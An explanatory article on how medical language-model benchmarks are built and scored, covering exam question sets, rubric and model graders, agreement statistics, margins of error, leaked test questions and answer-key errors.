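# Benchmarks for medical language models: exam questions, consultations, and human and model graders

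## What a medical benchmark measures and how answers are graded

A medical benchmark is a set of test cases plus a scoring procedure. Researchers use it to compare how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle medical questions. Some benchmarks consist of licensing exam questions, while others contain patients' messages, doctors' requests or whole simulated consultations. Nearly all give each model a single score, which people tend to quote without describing how it was calculated.

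### The four parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. In practice, the task is the items and the way the model is prompted, and the metric is a grader and a rule for adding up its verdicts.

An item is a single question, case or conversation in a benchmark, along with whatever a grader needs to score the answer. For an exam question, that is the correct letter. For an open question, it may be a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has 2,756 cases from online medical communities and 16,702 criteria for grading them, about six per case.

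Prompting covers everything the model receives before it answers, and seemingly minor choices can change the score. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, told two models to answer the same cases concisely, normally or in detail. The median answer from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 500 to about 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system, describes a more basic problem in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians. In 115 of them the user sends a follow-up message, but the public reference code passes only the last message to the model, so the model answers without seeing the earlier question.

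The grader that scores an answer can be a few lines of code that compare letters, a clinician, or another language model with scoring instructions (a model grader, often called "LLM-as-a-judge"). In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on model graders and 13.0% on human ratings. The review covers benchmarks in all subjects. Its papers stop in 2024, so the share of model graders is probably higher now.

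Finally, a rule combines the verdicts. An answer that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.9 under partial credit and zero under an all-or-nothing rule. Both rules are in use, sometimes in the same ranking. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) averages five medical benchmarks, of which two give partial credit and another, PhysicianBench, counts a case only if every checkpoint passes. Each benchmark has a weight of 20%, so 22 computing tasks from medical research count for as much as the 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional. Zhao and colleagues give partial credit, but no points for any item on which the answer contains a safety-critical error.

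### One complaint, four tests

An exam question might describe a 22-year-old with fever and tenderness whose stomach pain began around the navel and moved to the lower right, and offer four diagnoses. The model should pick appendicitis. The question writer has already gathered the facts, removed the irrelevant ones and included the right answer among the options, so the question tests only whether the model recognises a textbook pattern.

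An encyclopedia question is about medicine in general rather than a particular patient, such as "What are the common causes of stomach pain?" The model writes a few paragraphs, and the grader compares them with a reference answer. This tests general knowledge and the ability to explain it, but the comparison is difficult because a good answer may mention causes that the reference leaves out. In *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) scored such answers by counting the words they shared with the reference, and warned that the method may not suit medicine for this reason.

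In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published ChatGPT's reply to a patient who wrote only "I have a stomachache." The reply mentioned several possible causes and recommended rest, a warm compress, over-the-counter medicine, and seeing a doctor if things got worse. A doctor who received the same complaint asked where it hurt, how badly and for how long, then about nausea and fever, then about dinner the night before. The patient had eaten crayfish, and the doctor suspected acute gastroenteritis. ChatGPT's reply might have earned decent marks as an encyclopedia answer, but it failed as a consultation because it contained no questions. Human answers are not a perfect standard either, since the doctor went on to blame snail noodles, which the patient had never mentioned.

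A test can reveal that failure only if it responds to the model. In a single-turn test, the model receives all the information at once and answers once. In a multi-turn test, it exchanges several messages with a patient, who may be a simulated patient (a second program playing the part from a case description). Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, classify a test as interactive if the model's reply changes what it learns next. By that standard, a stored transcript to which the model adds one last message is not interactive.

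In a paired vote, a grader reads two replies to the stomachache message and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Doctors who compared replies for Zhang and colleagues preferred the team's model, HuatuoGPT, to ChatGPT in 58% of multi-turn cases, but to GPT-4 on only 10.5% of single-turn questions. A win rate doesn't show whether either reply was safe, because a reply can win even when both are bad.

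### From exam papers to rubrics

The exam format came first because it was cheap. Qiao Jin, a physician who researches medical AI, points out in an essay that with a fixed list of options, anyone can compute accuracy without hiring clinicians. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a dataset built from medical board exams in English and Chinese. The best method tested in the paper answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. Questions of this type no longer separate the leading models, which researchers call saturation. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, and all ten got between 311 and 318 right.

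The chat assistants that spread in 2023 answered open-ended questions in paragraphs, so graders could no longer just check a letter. Clinicians could read the answers, but this was slow and expensive, so researchers turned to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In May 2023, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT play the patient in 100 cases from 20 hospital departments while GPT-4 scored the models acting as doctors. Physicians did a smaller check. Support for using models as graders came largely from outside medicine. Li and colleagues trace it to MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, in which strong model graders agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

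Medical researchers quickly adopted model graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 healthcare studies from 2024 that used them, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Of these studies, 67% used at least one OpenAI model as a grader.

A single mark for a whole answer doesn't show what the grader rewarded, so some benchmarks use rubrics that score separate criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a rubric benchmark for Chinese practice, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Several other rubric benchmarks followed in 2026. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of HealthBench's consultations to Japanese drugs, guidelines and emergency numbers, and Zhao and colleagues linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to the passage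 that supports it. In late 2026, the InclusionMed Collaboration reviewed 388 candidate benchmarks and excluded three knowledge tests as saturated. It later excluded HealthBench too, because the benchmark no longer distinguished the eight trial models well enough.

### Who uses the scores, and construct validity

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the model, and sometimes they also write the benchmark. For example, OpenAI publishes HealthBench Professional and makes ChatGPT for Clinicians, which had the highest published score on that benchmark (0.590) when *MDIA* appeared in May 2026. *MDIA* notes this conflict of interest and argues that such scores are technical evidence and cannot replace clinical trials or the evaluation a regulator needs.

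Hospitals need to know which system will do a particular job at a price they can afford, and an overall score can be a poor guide to that. The InclusionMed Collaboration ranked GPT-6 Luna eighth of 22 models on reasoning but twentieth on tasks that require actions, such as working in a patient's record. In one comparison, models with similar overall scores differed about 24-fold in cost per task. Members of the public see the same rankings, but the scores mostly don't measure how well a chatbot answers a patient's question about, for example, stomach pain. The Collaboration classifies all five of its benchmarks as mainly testing work for health professionals or administrators.

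All these readers infer an ability from a score. Construct validity is the degree to which the score justifies that inference. The term comes from psychology. Psychologists can't measure depression directly, the way a thermometer measures temperature, so they use questionnaires and have to show that the answers track the illness.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tried the same check on MedQA in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They matched each exam question to ten real patients' notes in which the clinical decision depended on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly and 28% of the real cases. Its accuracy was still only 29% on real cases matched to questions it had got right, so success on an exam question was almost no help in predicting success on the matching cases. GPT-4 often gave no answer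 on the real notes, so the low figures partly reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones. The models in the study are now old, but the procedure would work on newer ones.

Zhao and colleagues reported a similar gap in 2026. Models that scored at least 0.975 on guideline questions scored between 0.182 and 0.447 when they had to spot the problem in a real laboratory report themselves. The researchers point out that the answer format and scoring also changed, so difficulty alone may not explain the drop.

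Validity can also fail when the final answer is correct. A test that scores only the diagnosis gives full marks to a model that gets it right by ordering a CT scan for every patient with a stomachache. For this sort of reason, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, want benchmarks to cover reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources. Bean and colleagues found some evidence of validity in only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed.

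### Measuring agreement between graders

None of this helps if the grader is unreliable. Researchers usually check reliability by having two graders mark the same answers and comparing their verdicts, and they report the agreement in three main ways.

Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 80 and both reject 4. They disagree on the other 16, and each accepts eight that the other rejects.

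Percent agreement is the share of answers with matching verdicts, here (80 + 4)/100 = 84%.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. Each grader accepts 88 answers out of 100. If both handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would both accept 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of answers and both reject 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, so they would agree on about 79% without reading anything. With $p_o$ for observed and $p_c$ for chance agreement,

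$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c} = \frac{0.84 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} \approx 0.24.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The F1 score for a verdict is 2a/(2a + d), where a is the number of answers on which both graders gave that verdict and d is the number on which they disagreed. This gives 160/176 = 0.91 for "acceptable" and 8/24 = 0.33 for "unacceptable", so macro-F1 is 0.62.

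The table compares this example with two others. In the middle column, half the answers are bad, and in the last column, the second grader accepts every answer without reading it.

| | Mostly good answers | Half good, half bad | Second grader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 80 | 42 | 88 |
| Both reject | 4 | 42 | 0 |
| Only the first accepts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the second accepts | 8 | 8 | 12 |
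| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 79% | 50% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The grader who reads nothing gets the highest percent agreement. When most answers are good, nearly all the agreement comes from answers that both graders accept, so the few bad answers, which could hurt a patient, barely affect the score. In the first column, 20 answers were rejected by at least one grader, but only 4 of them by both. This disagreement lowers both kappa and macro-F1, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance and macro-F1 gives the rare verdict as much weight as the common one.

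A kappa of 0.24 and a macro-F1 of 0.62 differ mostly because the two measures use different scales. Chance-level grading gives a kappa of 0 but a macro-F1 of about 0.5, and when two graders are equally strict, macro-F1 is exactly $(1+\kappa)/2$. A macro-F1 of 0.62 is therefore a weak result. Published results fit this relationship closely. Zhao and colleagues compared their model grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 judgments and report 94.5% agreement, a kappa of 0.861 and a macro-F1 of 0.930.

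Some researchers criticize kappa because it changes with the mix of answers even when the graders are equally careful. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a veterinary example. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. With the same number of agreements spread evenly over passes and failures, kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this paradox becomes noticeable once one category exceeds about 60%, and that an alternative statistic, AC1, stays close to the raw agreement. For medical grading, that stability has a drawback as well as a benefit, since AC1 is 0.80 for the first column of the table but 0.86 for the grader who accepts everything.

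Percentage agreement therefore means little unless we know how often the graders gave each verdict. Two physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues agreed on only 75.6% of judgments, but their kappa was 0.51, twice that of the worked example, because they marked criteria as met and unmet in nearly equal numbers. The reverse holds for the agreement of over 80% that helped to establish model graders in 2023, since a high percentage can come with a modest kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 newer model graders on MT-Bench and reports that 85% agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to balanced labels, but that seems backwards, because the two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 71%, which only lopsided labels produce.

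## Multiple-choice exam questions and how accuracy is calculated

A program scores multiple-choice exam questions by checking the letter the model chose, which avoids disagreement between graders. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. Few medical benchmarks are scored more objectively, but accuracy still depends on how researchers prompt the model, how the program finds the letter in the reply, and how many questions the test contains.

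### The main question sets

| Set | Origin | Language | Questions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | Questions in the style of the US licensing exam | English | 12,723, including 1,273 for testing | One answer from four or five |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams, 21 subjects | English | About 190,000 | One answer from four |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | English | 1,000 with expert labels, including 500 for testing | Yes, no or maybe |
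| MMLU, medical parts | Exams and study material in six subjects | English | About 1,100 | One answer from four |
| CMExam | China's medical licensing exam | Chinese | 68,119 | Usually five options |
| CMB-Exam | Chinese exams for several health professions | Chinese | 280,839, including 11,200 for testing | One or more answers from four to six |

Companies often advertise MedQA scores, sometimes as scores on the USMLE, the three-step exam for a US medical licence, but the two aren't the same. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) count MedQA among the datasets that approximate the USMLE from unofficial sources. For their main test, they bought practice material from the exam's board. In PubMedQA, unlike the other benchmarks, the model reads a study's abstract and uses it to answer the study's question. MMLU is a general test in 57 subjects,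 from which medical researchers usually take six, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

Question sets this large contain broken questions. For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) had a practising physician review samples. One MedMCQA question asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, but its options are just the letters A, B, C and D, with no angles. A MedQA question about a woman's nails refers to a photograph that isn't in the dataset.

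The mix of questions matters too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CMB*, built the CMB-Exam test by drawing 400 questions from each of 28 subcategories. Eight of these are pharmacist exams and five are physician exams, so the test has 3,200 pharmacist questions and 2,000 physician questions, although the full collection has almost four times as many questions for physicians as for pharmacists. Another subcategory is the politics paper of the graduate entrance exam, so 400 questions in this medical benchmark are not about medicine at all. (Wang and colleagues also list CMExam as a pharmacist exam, which seems to be a mix-up.)

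### Item types in Chinese licensing exams

Chinese medical exams sort their questions into lettered types. An A1 question, such as which symptom is typical of appendicitis, is a single sentence with one best answer. An A2 question first describes a patient. In types A3 and A4, several questions follow one case. A4 questions also add new facts along the way, so a patient who starts with stomach pain may have had an operation by the third question. B1 questions share a list of options, and each option may be correct for one question, several or none.

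The pharmacist exam adds type X, in which several options are correct and a candidate must choose all of them and nothing else. If the key is A, C and D, the answer "A and C" scores zero. With five options there are 26 ways to choose two or more, so a blind guess succeeds about 4% of the time. The all-or-nothing rule also lowers the scores of accurate models. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole set right only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. It would score 90% if each option counted separately. CMB-Exam mixes questions with one correct option and questions with several, so 80% on it is not equivalent to 80% on MedQA.

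### From prompt to percentage

Nori and colleagues used a very simple prompt. It consisted of a line introducing multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge, the question with its lettered options, and "Answer:" followed by an opening bracket, so that the model would write a letter next. The researchers also raised the probability of the valid letters so much that GPT-4 could write practically nothing else, which kept it from reasoning aloud or refusing.

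Accuracy also depends on whether the model sees solved examples before the question. A zero-shot test gives it none, while a five-shot test gives it five. On 2,173 official practice questions, GPT-4 scored 83.76% zero-shot and 86.65% five-shot. This difference of almost three points is larger than most gaps between leading models in 2026. The two scores are also easy to confuse, and the introduction to the paper that reports them gives the five-shot score as the zero-shot one.

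Current models usually reason before they answer, so a program has to find the answer in the text, a step called answer extraction. Warner and colleagues had to write an elaborate extractor because simpler ones marked correct answers as wrong. Small models and medically trained ones failed to follow the formatting instructions most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer.

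Their program first removes leftover reasoning and standardizes capitalization and punctuation. It accepts a lone letter or a letter followed by the option's text. If it finds neither, it searches for an answer near phrases such as "the answer is", then near the end of the reply, and tries to skip negations like "not C". As a last resort, it looks for the option's text in the first or last sentence. It still marks a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph as wrong. It also rejects a reply with the wrong letter but the right text, which is defensible, though a clinician might accept it.

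The program then compares each extracted answer $\hat a_i$ with the key $a_i$ and averages over the $n$ questions:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A refusal or an unreadable reply normally counts as 0. If a model is right on 95% of its readable answers but 4% of its replies are unreadable, it scores $0.96 \times 0.95 = 91.2\%$. Some researchers drop such replies instead, which would give this model 95%. Nori and colleagues compared GPT-4 with published ChatGPT scores that left out both indeterminate replies and questions with images, while GPT-4's scores included the image questions. The two models therefore had different denominators.

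The clearest case of a formatting failure is on Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard where Cohere's Command R+ scored 2.65%. Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Vals AI notes that the model had trouble with the required answer format and sometimes left out the answer letter. Llama 4 Maverick's 43.3% on the same leaderboard also looks suspicious, since the older Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.8%. A parsing problem seems more likely than such a loss of medical knowledge, although Vals AI doesn't mention one.

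### Guessing and the order of options

Blind guessing yields 25% with four options and 20% with five. On PubMedQA, random guessing yields 33%, but "yes" is correct a little more than half the time, so a model that always answers yes does much better than that. If a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $m$ options, its expected accuracy is

$$a = K + \frac{1-K}{m}.$$

At 60% accuracy, $K$, the share of questions answered without guessing, is therefore about 47% with four options and 50% with five. At 97.4% accuracy with four options, $K$ is 96.5%, so guessing inflates the scores of weak models but hardly affects those of the strongest models. Scoring by accuracy also encourages guessing, because a model that answers "I don't know" gets zero, while one that guesses among four options gets a quarter of a point on average.

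Models don't guess evenly among the options, and an option's position can affect whether they choose it. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice sets three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. On M-ARC, a set of 100 unusual medical questions, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 points, compared with 2 points across repeated runs in a fixed order, so most of the variation came from the shuffling. For GPT-5.1, the difference was 5 points with shuffling and 3 points without. These figures are rough because there were so few runs.

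Warner and colleagues also compared two versions of Medbullets, a set of exam-style questions from social media, one with four options and one with an extra wrong option. Accuracy often fell with the extra option, especially for small models, which they interpret as distractibility. But part of the fall comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly. By the formula above, a model that can answer half the questions without guessing loses 2.5 percentage points when a fifth option is added.

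### The margin of error

A test is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If the sample were random, the 95% margin of error would be $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions. For a score of 97.4% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, this gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.974 \times 0.026}{1273}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 percentage points. The model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anything from 96.5% to 98.3%. One question is worth 0.08 points, so a lead of a tenth of a point amounts to about one question.

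Smaller samples have larger margins of error. A score of 97.4% on 500 questions has a margin of 1.4 points, and GPT-4's 86.7% on a sample exam of 376 questions has a margin of 3.4 points. A one-point difference on a few hundred questions is therefore within the margin of error, although OpenEvidence (2023), a company that makes an AI search tool for doctors, wrote in a July 2023 press release that single-point differences on the USMLE translate into highly impactful differences in performance.

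If we treat two models' scores as independent, the margin of error for the difference between them is larger than for either score alone. On the Vals AI leaderboard, which uses 2,000 MedQA questions, this margin is about 1.2 points near the top, and the first twelve models are all within that distance of the leader. Comparing two models question by question can be more precise, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out, but it requires the individual answers, not just the averages. Models also tend to get questions that share a case wrong together, which makes the real margin wider than the formula gives.

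### Scores from 2023 to 2026

| Published | System | Score | Questions | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.65% | 2,173 official practice questions | Microsoft and OpenAI researchers |
| July 2023 | OpenEvidence | Over 90% | USMLE questions | OpenEvidence |
| 2025 | OpenEvidence | 100% | USMLE questions | OpenEvidence |
| April 2026 | o1 | 96.52% | 2,000 from MedQA | Vals AI |
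| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 500 from MedQA | Oermann and colleagues |
| September 2026 | OpenEvidence Darwin | 100% | 660 from MedQA | OpenEvidence |

GPT-4's result was surprising in 2023 because the pass mark is about 60% and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored 53.61% on the same questions. GPT-4 also correctly answered about 70% of the questions that referred to images without seeing the images, because the patient's history often contained enough information to work out the answer.

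The Vals AI leaderboard shows how MedQA scores have risen over time. GPT-3.5 scored 58.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 82.0%, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o 88.2%, and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, released in 2024, 96.5%. When Vals AI last updated the list in April 2026, o1 was still first, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.37%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, writing that almost all recent models score over 95%, although its own table lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.1%.

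These scores come from 2,000 questions that Vals AI drew at random from MedQA, not from the standard test of 1,273 US questions. At least 727 of the 2,000 are therefore outside the standard test, and models are more likely to have trained on those. A score of 96.52% would mean 1,930.4 correct answers out of 2,000, so Vals AI presumably averaged several runs or included the altered questions it made to test for racial bias.

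The 97.4% comes from a *Nature Medicine* study summarized in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Gemini scored highest, OpenEvidence's product scored 89.6%, and UpToDate's scored 88.4%. According to JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method.

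The 89.6% came from outside the company and is lower than the perfect score OpenEvidence itself announced in 2025, which Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. Both numbers could be right, because the two tests used different questions and may also have used different models and prompts.

OpenEvidence announced a second perfect score in September 2026, this time on MedQA with a new research model called Darwin. Bruce (2026) reported it on September 8 in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. OpenEvidence ran the test itself, so the description of MedQA as a fully independent benchmark in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* applies only to the questions.

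According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered 660 questions. That is about half as many as the standard test has, and the article doesn't explain why. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, which works out to two, five and six errors.

Darwin and Claude Fable 5 differ only on the two questions that Claude missed. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and both would favour Darwin a quarter of the time, so the result is not meaningful evidence that Darwin is better. GPT-5.6 Sol missed six questions. If it were as good as Darwin, all six would favour Darwin only about 1.6% of the time, so there is some evidence that Darwin did better than Sol on questions of this kind. The usual margin of error doesn't work for a score of 100%, because it comes out as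 zero. A common substitute is to estimate that after $n$ questions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 0.45% here.

A perfect score also requires a model to match the answer key on any question that nobody can answer as written. It can do that only by luck, by inferring the answer from the remaining clues, or by having seen the question before (contamination). OpenEvidence may have removed such questions, which would explain the 660, but that is a guess.

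### Averaging unlike tests

With MedQA saturated, researchers increasingly combine many benchmarks into a suite. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models in 71 configurations. On average, the models scored 0.784 on MedQA, 0.656 on MedMCQA and 0.236 on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with about ten options each. A plain average of such numbers would mix different scales, so the researchers use a win rate. Here a win means a higher score on a benchmark, not a preferred answer. For model $m$ on dataset $d$, with $M$ models in all,

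$$WR_d(m) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} w_{m,m',d},$$

where $w$ is 1 if $m$ scores higher than $m'$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. They then average over the datasets, weighting each by the logarithm of its number of questions.

Taken literally, this formula ignores the size of a win. A model that leads another by 0.1 points on MedQA and trails it by 30 points on medical calculations has one win and one loss.

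But the published win rates don't seem to follow the formula. The top model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, has 0.663, and models with fewer than 7 billion parameters average 0.373. The small models trail far behind on many sets, averaging 0.414 against 0.945 for large models on one set of easy questions about medical codes. By the formula, they should lose nearly every comparison and have win rates much closer to zero. The numbers would make more sense if the program compared models question by question, with a tie whenever both are right or both are wrong. A win rate would then be one half plus half the model's accuracy lead over its average opponent, and Gemini's 0.663 would mean an average lead of about 33 points. This is an inference from the results, but if it is correct, a gap of 0.02 between two models' win rates means a difference of about 4 points in accuracy.

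On either reading, the result depends on which other models are included. Two versions of Qwen3 30B each appear four times, at different levels of numerical precision, so a model that beats Qwen3 30B can get up to eight wins for it. The weights are debatable too. HEAD-QA, a Spanish exam benchmark, has 12,800 questions and M-ARC has 100, but HEAD-QA gets only about twice the weight. M-ARC also gets almost two thirds as much weight as MedQA, although its margin of error is more than 9 points for a typical model.

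The average also hides a model's weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the tests that a program can score, but eighth of twelve on the open-ended tests, which model graders scored. GPT-5.2 ranked fifth on the program-scored tests and first on the open-ended ones. More reasoning effort raised the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on nearly every set, but not on PubMedQA. A hospital that wants a model to read research abstracts would need the separate scores to see this.

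## Why high exam accuracy can mislead

A model can score 97% on MedQA because it knows a great deal of medicine, but part of the score can come from having read the questions during training or from cues in the answer options. The score is also calculated from an answer key that is sometimes wrong. Researchers can test for each of these problems, although most of the tests are better at detecting a problem than at ruling one out.

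### Looking for leaked questions

The main exam sets are public, and developers train language models on text from the internet, so the training data may include the test questions. Anyone who has that data can search it for the questions, usually by counting shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper about a medical reasoning model, reports 8-gram overlaps of 0.08% to 0.24% with four question sets and treats anything below 0.3% as negligible. But the search covered only the fine-tuning examples, not the much larger body of text used to train the base model.

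The team also tested the model on 100 new questions that physicians wrote about guideline updates from 2025. It scored 73.0%, compared with an average of 75.1% on the benchmarks, and the team concluded that this ruled out memorisation inflating the benchmark scores. That conclusion is too strong, because with 100 questions the margin of error is almost 9 points. The result is compatible with no inflation or with about 10 points of it.

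Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to probe the finished model to find out whether it was trained on test questions. Nori and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with a method called MELD, which prompts the model to reproduce a question and measures how closely the output matches the original text. On SQuAD 2.0, a general reading test, GPT-4 reproduced 17% of the questions with 99% overlap. Those questions were almost certainly in its training data, since such close matches to long passages are very unlikely to occur by chance. On the official practice questions for the US licensing exam, GPT-4 never reached 50% overlap.

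The second result is much weaker evidence than the first. A match is good evidence that a question was in the training data, but the lack of a match doesn't mean that it wasn't, as Nori and colleagues stress. A model can retain the answer to a question without the wording, just as a student might remember only that the answer to the question about the crying baby was "colic". In this case, the exam board's paywall around its practice questions was a separate reason to doubt a leak, but MedQA has no such protection.

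*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often a test for prior exposure to exam questions can fail. Models were fine-tuned on medical question sets, so they had seen the questions, but they regenerated a missing answer option only 14% to 21% of the time. A test that relied on this to detect exposure would have missed most of it.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 14 models only the answer options and asked for the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, though some of that may be inference, because four distinctive options can reveal the topic. If high scores depended on memorised questions, accuracy should fall on the questions a model couldn't reconstruct, but the strongest models' accuracy held up. This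 is only partly reassuring, because the models may have seen many of those questions too.

### Exams newer than the model

A more direct way to exclude a leak is to use questions that didn't exist when the model's training data ended. In *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested HuatuoGPT-II, a Chinese medical model, on China's national pharmacist exam of 21 October 2023, two weeks after they stopped collecting data for the model on 7 October. (The paper places the exam before the cut-off, which must be a slip, since the argument depends on the reverse.) The GPT-4 version in the comparison dates from June 2023, so its training data couldn't have included the exam either.

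The larger HuatuoGPT-II, with 13 billion parameters, scored 52.9% on the general pharmacy track, behind GPT-4's 57.3%. It scored 51.6% on the traditional Chinese medicine track, far ahead of GPT-4's 38.8%. Its average of 52.3% was the highest of the 12 models, but only 1.7 points above ERNIE Bot's, a general chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

The same paper gives most of these models' scores on CMExam, an older, public set of Chinese licensing questions. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how much lower the models scored on the fresh questions.

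| Model | CMExam | Pharmacist exam of October 2023 (average of both tracks) | Fall in points | Fall relative to CMExam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-II (13B) | 69.0% | 52.3% | 16.7 | 24% |
| HuatuoGPT-II (7B) | 65.8% | 47.6% | 18.2 | 28% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 63.6% | 50.3% | 13.3 | 21% |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 54.9% | 43.0% | 11.9 | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 46.5% | 36.2% | 10.3 | 22% |

A harder exam would explain most of the gap without any contamination, so the gap doesn't measure how much of each score came from leaked questions. HuatuoGPT-II lost the most points, and its developers had trained it on a large amount of Chinese medical text, so it may have seen leaked questions. But every model's score fell, and by fairly similar proportions. The pharmacist exam also includes all-or-nothing questions with several correct options, on which the 13B model scored 23.7% in one track and 17.5%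 in the other. The fresh exam does show that HuatuoGPT-II could compete with GPT-4 on questions it had never seen, which is what Chen and colleagues wanted to know.

Once an exam is published, its questions may end up in the training data of later models. LiveMedBench addresses this by adding new cases every week. Yan and colleagues describe a system in which language models collect discussions from four online medical communities and turn each one into a case description, a question and the physician's advice. The system then checks the advice against guidelines and research papers, and discards the whole case if the evidence contradicts any part of it. The answers are free text, which a model grades with a rubric, so the top score of 39.2%, from GPT-5.2, isn't comparable with an exam percentage.

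Of the 38 models that Yan and colleagues tested, 84% scored lower on cases posted after their training cut-off than on earlier ones. If the cut-off made no difference, we would expect about half to score lower, although the 38 results aren't independent because the models answered the same cases. Yan and colleagues take the decline as confirmation that contamination is a pervasive risk. But medicine also changes, and a model trained before a new guideline was published will do worse on new cases even if the old ones weren't in its training data. Giving the models access to current medical information recovered much of the loss, which fits outdated knowledge better than leaked answers.

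The label "contamination-free" also may not hold for newer models. The cases go back to January 2023, so a 2025 model's training data may include many of them, and only those posted after its cut-off are safe. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) go further in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate whenever they need new questions.

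### Errors in the answer key

Some questions have the wrong answer in the answer key. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from MedExQA, another medical question set, where one question asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The correct answer is the fifth nerve, but the key gives the ninth. Medical students found the error while removing faulty questions from several datasets.

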